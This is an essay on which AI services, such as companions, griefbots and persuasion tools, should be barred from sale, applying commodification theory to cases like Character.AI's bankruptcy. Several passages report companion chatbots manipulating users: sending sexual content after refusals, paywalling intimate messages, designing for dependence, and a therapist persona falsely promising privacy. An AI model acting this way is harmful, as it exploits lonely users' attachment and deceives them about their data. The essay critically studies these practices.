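# Which AI services should be blocked from sale or monetisation

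## What does it mean to block an AI service from sale or monetisation?

Most countries keep a few things out of trade. Citizens may not sell their votes, and almost everywhere a living person may donate a kidney but not sell it. Philosophers use the word "commodification" for making something an object of buying and selling, as distinct from giving it away, and they have argued for decades about where it should stop. That argument now extends to some AI services. These include AI companions, which are chatbots that people design or use for a continuing friendship, romance or sexual relationship, and griefbots, which imitate a particular dead person, usually from that person's messages, voice or images. Critics also object to systems built to persuade people or hold their attention.

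Replika, a companion app, lets people talk to it for free. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) recounts the researcher Claire Boine's experience with it. Boine had set the app to friendship mode, but within three minutes of downloading it, and after sixteen messages, the bot said it missed her and offered a selfie. It then sent a blurred, sexually suggestive picture and invited her to pay for a subscription to see it clearly. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) notes that Replika also charges for better memory of what users tell it. Nobody advertised anything to Boine, but a firm that has a person's confidences and attention could sell access to both.

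A legislature that objected to this could ban the app, or allow it but forbid the owner to charge for it. It could also allow the subscription but ban the blurred picture as a sales method, ban advertisements inside the chat, or close the erotic features to minors. These rules fall into four kinds.

| Restriction | What the rule does | AI example | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service ban | Nobody may offer the service, paid or free | The EU's AI Act forbids systems that infer workers' emotions on the job, except for medical or safety reasons | Britain forbids human reproductive cloning, for a fee or for nothing |
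| Sale ban | People may provide the service, but not for payment | An imaginary law under which a family may build a griefbot and no firm may charge for one | US law permits kidney donation and makes kidney sale a crime |
| Revenue-model ban | Firms may not earn in one particular way; other ways stay legal | A proposal to prohibit undisclosed advertising inside companion chats | Belgium treats paid loot boxes (random prizes in video games) as illegal gambling, while the games stay on sale |
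| Buyer restriction | Some people, usually minors, may not use a service or feature | Character.AI, a companion app, shut users under 18 out of open-ended chat | Shops may not sell cigarettes to children |

The advertising proposal is Figueroa's. Character.AI set its own rule, though a legislature could impose the same rule on every firm. An age-based buyer restriction like this one needs age assurance, a method of checking or estimating whether a user is a minor. A sale ban still allows non-commercial provision, in which the state, a charity, volunteers or the users themselves supply the service and no owner profits from its use. Any of the four can cause displacement, in which the trade moves to illegal, foreign or unregulated suppliers.

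### The services and their size

The most detailed figures on companions come from the bankruptcy of Character.AI, where people chat with AI characters that other users have often written. The company filed for protection from its creditors in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports figures from its chief executive's sworn declaration. The app had about 12 million monthly users worldwide, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. It took in $5.3 million in August 2026 and was losing $8–9 million a month. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, describes a separate court filing that counts about 163 million current and past users, but this total includes everyone who has ever tried the app and is a poor measure of how many rely on it. The declaration does not specify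 whether the two-hour average dates from before or after the company removed minors from open-ended chat, a process that began in October 2025.

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames legal, regulatory and operational trouble, and warns that the platform will close if no bidder wants to keep it running. Demand for AI companions persists. According to Figueroa, apps such as Replika and its Chinese counterpart, XiaoIce, have tens of millions of monthly users. Enjoy-AI Town, an app in which people live out invented lives among AI characters, earned about $91,000 a month in late 2025. In the thirty days to November 28, 2026, it earned $3.0 million, about 86% of it in the United States, according to *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Huxiu.

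Griefbots are a much smaller trade. Figueroa calls the industry fragmented and experimental, made up of scattered entrepreneurs and small businesses that have struggled to win customers' trust. Small private sellers seldom publish accounts, so reliable revenue figures are hard to find. Selling a griefbot also raises different ethical questions from selling an ordinary companion, because a companion is usually a fictional persona, whereas a griefbot imitates a real person with whom the buyer had a relationship before any firm was involved.

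Persuasion and attention-holding are purposes that a firm can build into almost any product. Engagement optimisation means designing or training a system to increase how long or how often people use it. Snapchat placed a chatbot called My AI directly in its users' contact lists, which Figueroa reads as an extension of the platform's existing business of collecting data and maximising engagement. There is no clear market figure for such design because firms record the revenue as advertising or subscriptions. Character.AI's two hours of use a day, which Rijo calls unusually high for any consumer app, gives some idea of the attention at stake. That use may not be the result of engagement optimisation, since people also spend long evenings on things they simply enjoy.

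### Who pays, and for what

With a subscription, the user pays, and wants the companion to stay and improve. Replika and a rival, Kindroid, charge for enhanced memory, unlimited messages and sexual content. Character.AI has sold memory, faster replies, newer models and chats without advertisements. Eom and colleagues argue that such platforms are really selling continuity, because a user who has built a relationship over months must keep paying for full access to it. The firm therefore earns money from the user's reliance. Their argument rests on how the firms set their prices. The study also interviewed 20 long-term users recruited through Reddit, who gave vivid accounts of attachment, but these interviews cannot show how many subscribers pay to keep a relationship.

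In-app purchases are single payments that let the user progress immediately. In Enjoy-AI Town, users spend Coins on food and gifts, which raise a character's intimacy level, and Hearts to unlock story chapters and central interactions. They can also buy a subscription that makes the relationship advance faster. The user is again the one paying, and no monthly fee limits the total. Figueroa cites a press report of a woman who discovered that her husband had spent $10,000 on purchases for a virtual girlfriend, though this single case doesn't show what users typically spend.

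Advertising adds a different payer, the advertiser, who wants attention and eventually a purchase, and has no stake in whether the conversation did the user any good. More time in the app means more ad space to sell, so advertising gives the owner a more direct reason for engagement optimisation than a flat subscription does. Character.AI introduced advertisements in mid-2025. By Rijo's account, they brought in about $0.5 million that July and $2.5 million in August 2026, against $2.8 million from subscriptions. A revenue-model ban on advertising would therefore have cost the company 47% of its income in a month when it was already losing money. For a firm in that position, such a ban could have the same effect as a service ban, even if nobody had decided to close the service.

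A firm can make money from users' data by reusing it or selling it. A firm that reuses the data receives no outside payment for it, but feeds users' disclosures back into its models, and the improved models draw out further disclosures. Eom and colleagues regard this internal loop, rather than sale to advertisers, as the usual pattern among companion platforms. If the firm sells the data, the buyer wants whatever the records can yield, and the user may never learn who the buyer is.

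That second possibility is at issue in the Character.AI bankruptcy. The company's privacy policy had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." It then put their chats up for auction. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that 42 state attorneys general have asked the court to stop the sale, which covers more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The records include chats about self-harm and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists, and the risk scores the company assigned to users it had flagged. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts that one such therapist character had told testers that whatever they shared would stay private. The states object that the deal does not limit what the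 buyer may do with the records.

A newly formed company opened the bidding at $10 million for the consumer app and the user data together. Its backer is the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Even if the whole sum were for the data, it would be less than fifty cents per American account. The court has since ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale, according to North Carolina's attorney general, whose announcement appears in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). A law against advertising in companion chats would not have applied to this proposed sale.

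Firms can also take fees from third parties, such as retailers, political campaigns or lobbies, that want to change what users buy, how they vote or what they think. Ordinary advertising overlaps with this practice, but it is recognisable as advertising. A companion that works a product recommendation into a consoling message gives the user no such warning. Figueroa bases the case for a prohibition on this difference, arguing that people come to a companion expecting care and that a sales pitch in the same tone exploits that expectation. Figueroa concedes that the loss from any single hidden advertisement would probably look trivial. The argument depends on the scale of the practice and on the claim that it corrupts the whole conversation, a harm that is harder to measure than a financial loss.

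### What exactly is the objection to?

The economist Alvin Roth calls an exchange a "repugnant transaction" when the parties want it but other people think it should not be allowed. An exchange can be repugnant in this sense even if the disapproval is not a good reason for a law.

The philosopher Debra Satz calls a market noxious when weak agency, vulnerability, or extreme harm to individuals or society makes it objectionable. Buyers or sellers have weak agency when they cannot properly judge what they are agreeing to. Satz objects to the conditions of a trade, so selling the same good may be fine in one setting and noxious in another.

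The legal scholar Margaret Radin calls something market-inalienable if people may give it away but not sell it, such as a kidney. One common reason for treating something this way is the semiotic objection, which holds that selling it expresses a wrong attitude towards it or towards people.

These terms leave open which part of a trade is objectionable. Agmon (2024), in *The moral limits of what, exactly?*, complains that philosophers use "markets", "putting a price on" and "buying and selling" interchangeably, and separates four dimensions of exchange. Alienation is the transfer of a good or service to another person, with or without payment. Commodification is buying and selling it, for money or by barter. Marketization is trading it within a market, with competition, unequal purchasing power, and prices that depend on what people want and can afford. Privatization is moving something the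 public used to provide into private hands.

Agmon's examples show that an objection to alienation, commodification, marketization or privatization need not be an objection to the others. People who think voters should never transfer their votes object to alienation, so for them giving a vote to a friend is as bad as selling it. Suppose a government bought kidneys at a fixed price and allocated them, also at a fixed price, by medical need. A critic worried about rich patients exploiting poor sellers in a market might have no objection left, but a critic who thought organs should never have a price would object as much as before. The state pays judges, so their services are commodified, yet judges may not give judgments free to whomever they like. Some philosophers object to privatizing prisons because they hold that punishment must express public condemnation, which a private prison cannot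 do. On that view, a prison run by a charity would be no better than one run by a company.

People can support a ban on one dimension because they object to another. Agmon imagines Hanna, a social worker who sees nothing wrong in principle with buying and selling babies for adoption but objects to a market price determining a child's value. Hanna may still want all such sales banned if she believes that no workable law could allow them while preventing market pricing. Her support for the ban then depends on a prediction about regulation, and better evidence could change her mind. The same is true of someone who objects only to hidden advertising in AI companions but supports banning all sales of them because hidden advertising seems impossible to police.

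Applied to AI, the taxonomy distinguishes objections that sound alike. Someone who thinks no family should give a dead father's voice to anybody objects to alienation. A free griefbot offends that person as much as a paid one, so a sale ban would not address the objection. Someone who dislikes putting a price on affection objects to commodification and could accept the same AI companion free from a charity. Complaints that richer users get a companion with a better memory, or that rival apps compete to keep people talking, concern marketization. Public purchase at a fixed price might address them, even though companies would still be paid. Privatization is less relevant here because no state ran companions before companies did, though it would matter if a public health service replaced its counsellors with a firm's chatbot.

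Barter makes the sale ban harder to draft. Agmon counts barter as commodification, and a companion that charges no money but takes users' disclosures and attention in return is arguably bartering. If the law defined payment as money, a firm could drop its subscription, keep the chat logs and make its money from advertising. If the law also counted data as payment, it would need a way to distinguish a companion that takes disclosures as payment from a free app that stores users' messages only to function.

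## Can it be wrong to sell what may be given away?

A ban on selling AI companions would leave free ones legal, which makes sense only if payment can make an acceptable thing wrong. Several philosophers argue that it can, mostly in disputes about sex, surrogacy, kidneys and prizes. In those disputes, a person usually sells something of their own. With an AI companion there is no such person, so how well each argument applies depends largely on how much it relies on the seller.

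### How payment might spoil a good

In his lecture *Markets, Morals, and Civic Life* (Sandel and Hoffmann, 2005), the political philosopher Michael Sandel observes that someone short of friends cannot solve the problem by hiring one. The hired person may be a helpful therapist but is not a friend. A bought kidney, however, works as well as a donated one. Sandel places the Tianjin Apology Company in China between these two cases. For a fee, its employees apologised to a client's estranged lover or business partner. In a later essay for Boston Review, he adds the example of best men who paid $149 for a custom-written wedding toast. The toast may bring the couple to tears, but perhaps only while they believe the best man wrote it.

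Sandel calls this effect corruption, and his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Friendship and the practices around it depend on certain attitudes, such as sympathy, generosity and attentiveness.
2. Buying and selling those practices puts market values in place of these attitudes.
3. A practice that loses the attitudes it depends on becomes a lesser thing, even if it still works and everyone consented.
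4. So there is a moral reason not to sell it.

He distinguishes this from the complaint that a peasant who sells a kidney to feed his family has no real choice. A fairer society would remove that complaint, but a sale between two rich people who fully understood what they were doing could still involve corruption.

Free chatbots make it possible to test Sandel's wedding toast example in a way he couldn't. A best man can now get a toast from a chatbot for nothing, and a couple who found out would probably feel about as let down as if he had spent $149 on it, because their friend didn't write it. In Sandel's cases, outsourcing always involved payment, so it was easy to blame the money.

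Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, bases her argument on the different ways people value things. *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended* (Rondel, 2021) sets out five norms that Anderson finds in modern markets. Buyers and sellers deal impersonally. Each may pursue their own advantage. A seller can withhold the goods from anyone who doesn't pay, and one person's use leaves less for others. The market responds to what people want, whatever their reasons. A dissatisfied customer can leave but has no right to a say in how the seller makes the product.

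Intimate relationships depend on commitment to a particular person, which fits badly with most of that list. *The Argument from the Debasement of Ideal Value* (Danaher, 2022) quotes Anderson's account of sex as a shared good, which each partner can have only if the other offers it in the same spirit. A paying client gets gratification but not the shared good. Her wider argument has five steps.

1. People value different goods in different ways, and market norms suit the goods that people value for their use.
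2. People can fully realise some goods, intimacy among them, only by exchanging them as gifts.
3. A market in such a good can wear away the social setting in which people are able to value it as a gift.
4. Freedom includes having significant opportunities to value different goods in different ways.
5. So a state that cares about freedom has a case for restricting that market.

The step about freedom is the least familiar. *commodification and the freedom to enjoy a common social meaning* (2015) uses a couple, Jane and Kevin, to explain it. Jane wants to give Kevin sexual pleasure that has nothing to do with money. Anderson thinks a culture that accepts prostitution makes this harder for her.

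According to Semrau (2017), in *A Mistake in the Commodification Debate*, Anderson uses "commodity" only for goods whose production, exchange and enjoyment follow market norms exclusively. On this view, payment alone doesn't make something a commodity. A free AI companion whose owner tunes it to increase the time users spend in the app could therefore be more of a commodity than one that charges a modest fee and whose owner is content for users to log off.

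Margaret Radin (1987) argues in *Market-Inalienability* that treating parts of the self as tradable goods damages people even before anything is sold. She distinguishes fungible property, which its owner can exchange for money without loss, from personal property, which has become bound up with who the owner is. She regards people's work, politics, friendships and sexuality as parts of them. Workers who come to think of their labour as a commodity cut their daily life off from their idea of themselves, and those who refuse to think that way feel estranged from people who do. However strong an attachment is, it makes a thing personal in Radin's sense only if it is good for people, as attachment to a home usually is and a robber baron's attachment to his empire is not.

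To get from there to a law against selling, Radin considers what she calls the domino theory.

1. It is morally important that people can have a certain thing, such as sex or children, outside the market.
2. Once some people sell it, everybody starts to think of it in terms of its price, and the unpriced version disappears.
3. So the law should forbid the sale, even between willing parties.

Radin doesn't assume that market thinking always spreads. Many people know what their house would sell for and still don't think of it as money. She does expect market thinking to spread with babies, because a baby trade would put a price on eye colour and predicted IQ, and parents and children outside the trade could hardly avoid working out their own prices. Sex is harder because of what she calls the double bind. Allowing its sale may deepen the oppression of poor women, while banning it takes away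 an income that some of them judge better than the alternatives. So although she thinks commodification injures the self, she recommends rules about how people organise the sex trade. Her "incomplete commodification" would decriminalise prostitution but prohibit pimping, recruitment and probably advertising.

### The reply that money means what we make it mean

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue in *Markets Without Limits* (2016) that people may do for money whatever they may do for free, special circumstances aside. They challenge opponents to name a case in which the wrong comes from the sale and not from the thing sold. Child pornography is not such a case, because possessing it is wrong even if it was a gift.

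Brennan and Jaworski's main target is the semiotic objection, which holds that selling certain things expresses disrespect. They answer that cultures decide what payment expresses. Rondel recounts their example of the Merina, among whom a man gives his wife cash after sex as a mark of respect and would insult her by not paying. People in the West buy dogs and love them. If a convention about money is harmful, Brennan and Jaworski want people to change it. They argue that if a kidney market would save patients who now die waiting, and the only objection is that payment looks disrespectful, people should learn to see payment differently. They have acted on this principle by selling acknowledgements in their book.

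Jessica Flanigan, who defends the decriminalisation of sex work, attacks Anderson's argument more directly. Danaher reports her point that restaurants and cleaning firms have long sold domestic services, yet cooking someone dinner is still a gift. He adds that a critic would have to show how the inferior version keeps people from the better one. He thinks this is hard to show, though he takes the worry more seriously for a technology that a great many people use.

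### Three counter-replies

Sparks argues in *Can't Buy Me Love* that buying a thing shows, in every culture, that the buyer prefers it to what they could have had instead. Some attitudes can't be bought, because they are responses to particular reasons. Admiration, for example, is a response to qualities that someone finds admirable, so a person who pays for it gets only an imitation. Someone who keeps buying the imitation when they could have earned real admiration shows how little they care about the real thing.

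Sparks says the argument works only if the bought good resembles the gift and interferes with it, and if the gift is available without too great a burden. He concedes that such objections will seldom justify legal limits, and he thinks votes are the best case. A voter who sells a vote cannot also give it, and a politician who buys enough votes can win without anyone's approval.

Brennan and Jaworski could answer that this is an argument about consequences, so the objection holds only if the trade drives out the gift. Sparks replies with the example of a man who tosses a bowling ball out of a fourth-floor window. Even if he hits nobody, he has shown a careless attitude to the pedestrians below.

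Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, grants that the symbolism of money is a convention and that people may discard it. He argues that an act can still embody a stance towards something without symbolising anything. When his father bakes him a pie, Layman treats it as a gift by thanking him and putting it somewhere cool. A cruel joke at his mother's expense would be disrespectful even in a culture where such jokes symbolised noble independence. In the same way, bidding for a child at an auction applies the norms of price to a child. Whether that is wrong depends on how people ought to value children, which facts about convention don't settle. Layman takes no position on whether any particular objection of this kind succeeds, or on what the law should do if one does.

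Rondel adds that critics of commodification rarely mind an isolated exchange, such as one at a garage sale, which he calls an incidental market. They object to pervasive markets, in which laws and institutions make buying the regular way to get something. He also argues that comparing costs and benefits assumes that the market delivers the same good as the alternative. If selling friendship yields something other than friendship, we cannot claim that the market supplies friendship more efficiently.

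Layman's reply seems the most secure of the three, because it holds even if everything Brennan and Jaworski say about symbols is right. But it is only a template, since someone still has to show that a particular stance is wrong. Sparks's argument holds only for a small class of goods. Rondel is right that nobody can evaluate a market without first saying what the good is, but that is hard to do for friendship. Danaher doubts that friendship has a single ideal form. Many real friendships fall well short of the Aristotelian standard of a shared life, and he doesn't think they are all worse for it.

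A successful objection to selling something does not settle whether the law should ban the sale. Debra Satz, replying to Sandel in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, asks whether anyone wants to forbid bought toasts or gifts of cash, and answers that a liberal society gives people the right to be crude. Semrau adds that even if every transaction in a market is bad, a ban might make things worse by the same standard used to condemn them. To justify a ban, a critic has to compare the world with the market to the best available world without it.

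### What does the owner of a companion sell?

The owner of an AI companion sells access to a software persona. No human being sells affection or the use of their body. Unless the system has feelings of its own, no seller's self is at risk in the way Radin describes. Nor would a ban cost a poor woman her income. But buyers may face a version of the double bind. A lonely person may prefer an evening with a paid companion to the one they would otherwise have, and a ban would take the companion away without giving them a friend. If something other than the software is being turned into a commodity, there are four plausible candidates.

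Someone who talks every night to an AI companion that never objects may become less able to tolerate friends who do. That would be a serious harm to the buyer's capacity for relationships, but the buyer hasn't sold that capacity to the firm, and a free companion would do the same damage.

After some months, a companion that remembers what its user has told it may have become personal in Radin's sense, meaning that the user could not accept another companion or a refund without loss. The firm still owns the companion and can raise the fee. Landlords have similar power over people's homes, and many places allow rent but limit sudden increases and evictions. A comparable rule might require a firm to give notice before it alters or deletes a persona, or stop it from charging users to recover old memories. Radin accepts that people can become attached to the wrong things, so her test would first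 require us to decide whether attachment to a chatbot is good for people.

**The social meaning of friendship.** The fear is that people who get used to paying for a companion will begin to judge their friends as services. Natalie Gold, a philosopher who studies how payment can displace other motives, argues that markets can break down only relatively fragile shared understandings. Friendship doesn't look fragile. Almost everyone agrees that a hired friend, Sandel's opening example, isn't a friend, and that agreement has survived centuries of paid company. The trade in AI companions may be too new for any change to have shown. Still, the claim is a prediction, and a free app with as many users would affect the idea of friendship in much the same way as a paid one.

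**The buyer's disclosures.** These are the most literal commodity of the four, because they are written records that one firm keeps and another can buy. The proposed sale of Character.AI's chat logs would put a price on what users told characters posing as therapists. But the wrong may not begin with the sale. People may publish their own secrets for money, as memoirists do. A friend who passes on a confidence does wrong even if nobody pays for it, and so does a firm that gives its logs to a partner for free. Brennan and Jaworski could accept a prohibition on those grounds. Payment adds a reason to draw out more confidences than the conversation needs. A rule against breaching confidences would therefore cover free transfers as well as sales, while removing the incentive would mean stopping the firm from profiting from the records.

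Selling an AI imitation of a real person puts that person's own attributes up for sale, as the baby's are in Radin's example, and the person, like the baby, may have had no say. Examples include griefbots and companions modelled on a living celebrity or a former partner. Consent appears to matter more than money. An actor might license a voice for a fee without wronging anyone, while a free imitation of someone who refused wrongs them. If the person is dead, there is the further problem of who can consent for them.

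A free service could do much the same wrong in three of these cases. The exception is the paywall around something that has become personal to the user, where the problem is a particular way of charging.

### Cruel companionship

*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) makes the fullest case that these products commodify intimacy. It borrows the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises a good life but stands in its way. Muldoon and Parke think AI companions work like this for some users and describe three mechanisms.

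The first mechanism is emotional investment. The app rewards intimate disclosure with instant affirmation until the user relies on it to manage their moods. The second is one-sided control. Only the user can be hurt, while the developer can rewrite the companion's personality or change its price without asking. When Replika's owner, Luka, removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some users were so distressed that the moderators of Reddit forums felt they had to post suicide-prevention information. The only remedy those users had was the one Anderson associates with markets, which is to stop using the product. The third is substitution, in which time with the companion replaces practice at human relationships and makes them harder to go back to.

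Muldoon and Parke link these mechanisms to money through what they call the engagement–wellbeing paradox, in which a firm that promises to relieve loneliness can earn more by prolonging it. They cite a study of Google Play reviews that found roughly 800 reports of Replika introducing unwanted sexual content and ignoring requests to stop. Some users of companion apps received a voice message, with a note about how intimate it felt to send one, but had to pay to hear it. They also report an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions and could earn five times that if they advertised the way social media platforms do. At those rates, a person who talked to a companion for two hours a day would bring in under two dollars a month by subscription and about nine with advertising.

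Muldoon and Parke contend that firms sell a stereotype of the endlessly available woman and offer ethnic traits as options for customers to pick. This may be the closest the literature comes to identifying a human seller, since real groups supply the material and get nothing for it. But a free companion could carry the same stereotypes, as many novels and films do, so the objection is more to content than to sale.

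The article is theoretical and draws on marketing, app design and other people's studies. It doesn't measure what happened to a group of users. Muldoon and Parke accept that companions may relieve loneliness, that a firm's interests and its users' can coincide up to a point, and that the dynamics don't affect everyone.

Much of the cruelty they describe comes from the companion being artificial. It has no needs of its own, no body and no real understanding, and none of that would change if a charity ran it. Their case against selling companions therefore has to rest on the locked messages, the marketing to lonely people and the design for dependence. Their account is also hard to test. They describe some users as kept in "managed survival", with just enough comfort to cope and too little to change anything. If a user feels less lonely after a month, that could count equally as evidence for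 or against this description. Only a comparison with what the same people would have done without the app could show which reading is right.

Muldoon and Parke's evidence fits Layman's objection better than Sandel's. A buyer can hardly disrespect a persona that has no feelings, but a firm that sends a locked voice message to someone who has just confided in the companion uses their attachment to charge them more. That would be a wrong way to treat a lonely person in any culture, whatever money symbolised there.

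### Novels, therapists and hired company

People already buy comfort from several sources without much objection. Novelists, for example, sell stories about imaginary people whom readers love and grieve for, though the characters never love them back. If one-sided feeling were enough to make a sale wrong, selling fiction would be wrong too. Unlike an AI companion, a novel ends, and its reader knows the price at the start. It also can't detect that the reader is having a bad night and charge for the next page.

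Therapy is a closer comparison, because the client discloses a great deal and pays for attention. Sandel himself compares a therapist to a friend. A private therapist who charges by the session also has a financial reason to keep clients coming, as does a company that owns an AI companion. The accepted answer has been to restrain that incentive with duties of confidentiality, professional standards and the threat of losing a licence. A therapist who interrupted a client's confession to sell a more expensive service would probably face a complaint.

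People who are paid to keep someone company can still care about them. Satz's reply in Boston Review mentions the paid caregiver who becomes attached to the children she looks after. The caregiver can do so because she is a person and the wage is only one of her reasons for being there. No AI companion is known to have feelings of that kind, so its buyer gets the service without the possible attachment. That makes it a worse purchase but not a wrongful one, provided the buyer understands what it is.

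### Which rules follow

Sparks separates what a person should be willing to buy from what a state should forbid, and much of this literature addresses only the first question. Someone may decide that paying for an AI companion while ignoring their friends shows the wrong priorities, and may say so to a friend who does it. This is a social norm, like the one that already makes people hide that they bought the toast they gave. It applies equally to a free companion, because the friends are neglected either way.

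Bans on particular revenue models have firmer support. A law could allow subscriptions but forbid firms to sell locked messages in the middle of an intimate exchange, hide advertising in a companion's advice or profit from chat logs. Radin's scheme for prostitution is similar, in that it keeps the basic trade legal but bans some ways of organising it. Such a law also does better on Semrau's comparison than closing the service would, because the lonely user keeps the companion, but only if the firm can survive on its remaining revenue. Where a firm depends on advertising as heavily as Character.AI did, legislators have to make the comparison as if they were banning the service.

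A ban on all payment for companions is harder to defend on these grounds. It would have to rest on a wrong that occurs whenever people pay for a companion and never when the companion is free. The clearest wrongs found so far either occur in free services too or arise only from a particular way of charging.

A service ban fits cases in which giving the service away would also wrong somebody, such as a sexual companion that imitates a living person who has refused. Brennan and Jaworski could support that ban without changing their position, since the companion would be wrong even if it were free. Muldoon and Parke's argument would justify banning companions in general only with evidence that the apps leave people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

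## When do harm, weak judgement or unequal power justify restricting a market?

Objections to selling friendship or intimacy depend on an account of what those things are, and many of them apply to free services too. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, Debra Satz (2010) focuses instead on how a market affects people's standing relative to one another. She doesn't think a price shows that anybody values a thing wrongly, since she takes a salary for teaching and still expects people to respect her teaching. By her definition, people have equal standing if each can make claims on the others without begging or pushing anyone around.

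Markets can reduce one person's power over another. Satz (2023), in *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets*, recalls Adam Smith's view that trade freed workers from dependence on a single lord, because someone with a thousand customers depends on no single one. But selling labour differs from selling apples, because a job changes the person who does it. Smith feared that a worker who repeated a few simple operations all day would lose the ability to judge public affairs. An AI companion may resemble a job in this respect, because talking to it for two hours a day may change a person's habits.

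### Satz's four tests

Two of Satz's tests concern the people who enter a market, and two concern its results.

Agency is weak when people don't know important facts about what they are agreeing to. A woman who has never been pregnant, for example, may be unable to foresee how it will feel to hand over a child she has agreed to bear for someone else. Agency is also weak when one person makes the deal and another bears the consequences, as when parents send a child out to work.

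Vulnerability means weak bargaining power. Someone who needs a thing desperately, or can get it from only a few sellers, will accept almost any terms. Satz worries about such a deal even if it leaves that person better off, because nobody with a decent alternative would have agreed to it.

A market does extreme harm to individuals when it leaves them below a minimum level of well-being or of control over their own lives, so ordinary losses don't count. It does extreme harm to society when it damages the conditions for equal standing. Child labour can do this by leaving people with too little education to claim their rights as adults. A trade in votes would do it even if every buyer and seller were happy with the price, because the rich would gain more say over laws that bind everyone.

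A market can be noxious if it scores high on just one of Satz's tests. She doesn't define "high" numerically, and she expects reasonable people to disagree about it. Hicks (2013) points out in *Satz' Account of Noxious Markets* that a market can fail her tests even if it is perfectly efficient and everyone in it consented.

Brouwer (2014), in *Discussing Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, objects that weak agency and vulnerability are too common to tell good markets from bad ones. Many people who buy fast food don't know its long-term risks, and some people who buy fruit are very poor, yet hardly anyone finds those markets noxious. Rutger Claassen concludes that weak agency and vulnerability matter only when they lead to extreme harm. Brouwer doesn't go that far, because Satz gives examples of noxious markets that don't depend on extreme harm, including those for products aimed at young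 children and products that rely on deception. He thinks she still needs to explain what sets those cases apart.

On Claassen's view, nobody can call a market in AI companions noxious without evidence of serious harm. Satz's view implies that such a market is noxious even without that evidence if the companions are aimed at eight-year-olds or deceive adults about what they are buying.

### Five AI services under the tests

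Brouwer also observes that almost any market looks noxious before anyone regulates it. A car market without traffic laws, driving tests or safety standards would fail most of Satz's tests. The ratings below therefore apply to services as firms typically sell them now, and a new rule could change the ratings. "Unknown" means the evidence is missing or too weak to support a rating.

| Service | Weak agency | Vulnerability | Extreme harm to individuals | Extreme harm to society |
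|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Low to medium: users can check many answers, but few know what the firm trained it to do | Low: rival firms sell close substitutes | Low for most users; the rate of rare severe cases is unknown | Unknown: depends on whether reliance weakens people's own judgement |
| Companion for adults | Medium: buyers know it is software but may not foresee their attachment | Medium, and high for isolated people: one firm controls the persona they know | Unknown: severe cases exist, but their rate and causes are uncertain | Unknown: depends on whether users treat other people worse |
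| Companion for minors | High for young children, medium for older teenagers: they have less experience by which to judge it | High: they depend on adults who may not know they use it | Unknown rate, though the possible harm is grave | Unknown: depends on whether it replaces practice at dealing with equals |
| Griefbot | High for the dead person, who cannot take part in the deal; medium for the buyer | High soon after a death | Unknown: it might ease grief or prolong it | Low: the trade is small and affects few outsiders |
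| Political persuasion service | Low for the campaign that buys it; high for voters who don't know who is addressing them | Low for the buyer; medium for voters, who cannot match a campaign's resources | Low: a changed opinion rarely ruins anybody | High if it changes many votes; its effect in real elections is uncertain |

The rating for minors covers a wide range of ages. Satz's example is young children, but a seventeen-year-old can often judge a product about as well as an adult. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once, though having used one once is weak evidence of dependence.

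The weakest party in the sale of a griefbot is the dead person it imitates, not the buyer. Satz counts agency as weak whenever someone depends on others to transact on their behalf, and a dead person depends completely on relatives and a firm. Permission given in life would partly solve this problem, but informing the buyer better would not.

The buyer of a political persuasion service is usually a campaign that knows exactly what it wants, but the people at risk are voters, who aren't parties to the sale. Satz would forbid the sale of votes but only regulate the market in political information. A persuasion service belongs with political information, because voters keep their votes and may ignore the message. Satz describes two views of democracy that affect how strict the rules should be. If democracy means that citizens have equal power, the main problem is that a rich campaign can buy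 more persuasion than a poor one, and a spending cap would help. If it means that citizens reason together about the common good, hidden persuasion does damage even when every party can afford it.

### From a noxious market to a rule

Satz says that a noxious market shouldn't always be banned. The remedy should depend on which test the market fails. More information may help where agency is weak, and higher incomes or another source of supply may help where people are vulnerable. She would forbid a trade altogether when it is incompatible with equal standing, as she thinks vote-selling and voluntary slavery are. Even a justified ban may fail. Heroin and cocaine, for example, are so easy to trade that a lucrative black market has survived attempts to suppress it.

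This approach supports clear warnings about attachment and price rises on AI companions for adults, and limits on what the firm may do to a persona that someone already relies on. It supports a buyer restriction for young children, since no warning would give a child an adult's judgement. It offers little support for a sale ban in either case, because a free companion could leave its users just as ill-informed and dependent.

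In *A Mistake in the Commodification Debate*, Semrau argues that Satz's tests can show that a market is objectionable without showing what a legislator should do about it. To decide that, he thinks, the legislator must also compare the market with what would replace it. In one of his examples, a legislator can close the market in women's sexual labour by pressing a button, but demand will then shift to sex robots, which do even more damage to the way people value sex. A legislator who wants to close the market to prevent that kind of damage shouldn't press the button. Satz accepts that bans can backfire, so the disagreement is mostly about whether her tests are useful before anyone has made the comparison. They are useful at least for identifying which harms to compare.

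### Prostitution, gender equality and sexual chatbots

Satz argues that prostitution is objectionable mainly because of what it does to the standing of women. She doesn't think selling sex is degrading in itself, because people have very different relationships with their own sexuality, and many ordinary jobs also give an employer control over a worker's body. She also doesn't think that weighing costs and benefits explains what is wrong with it.

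1. In many societies, women have lower standing than men, which shows in stereotypes, violence and exclusion as well as in income.
2. Prostitution presents women as the sexual servants of men, and no comparable practice presents men as the servants of women.
3. That image affects how men see women in general and how women see themselves.
4. So prostitution helps to keep women's standing low, including that of women who have nothing to do with it.

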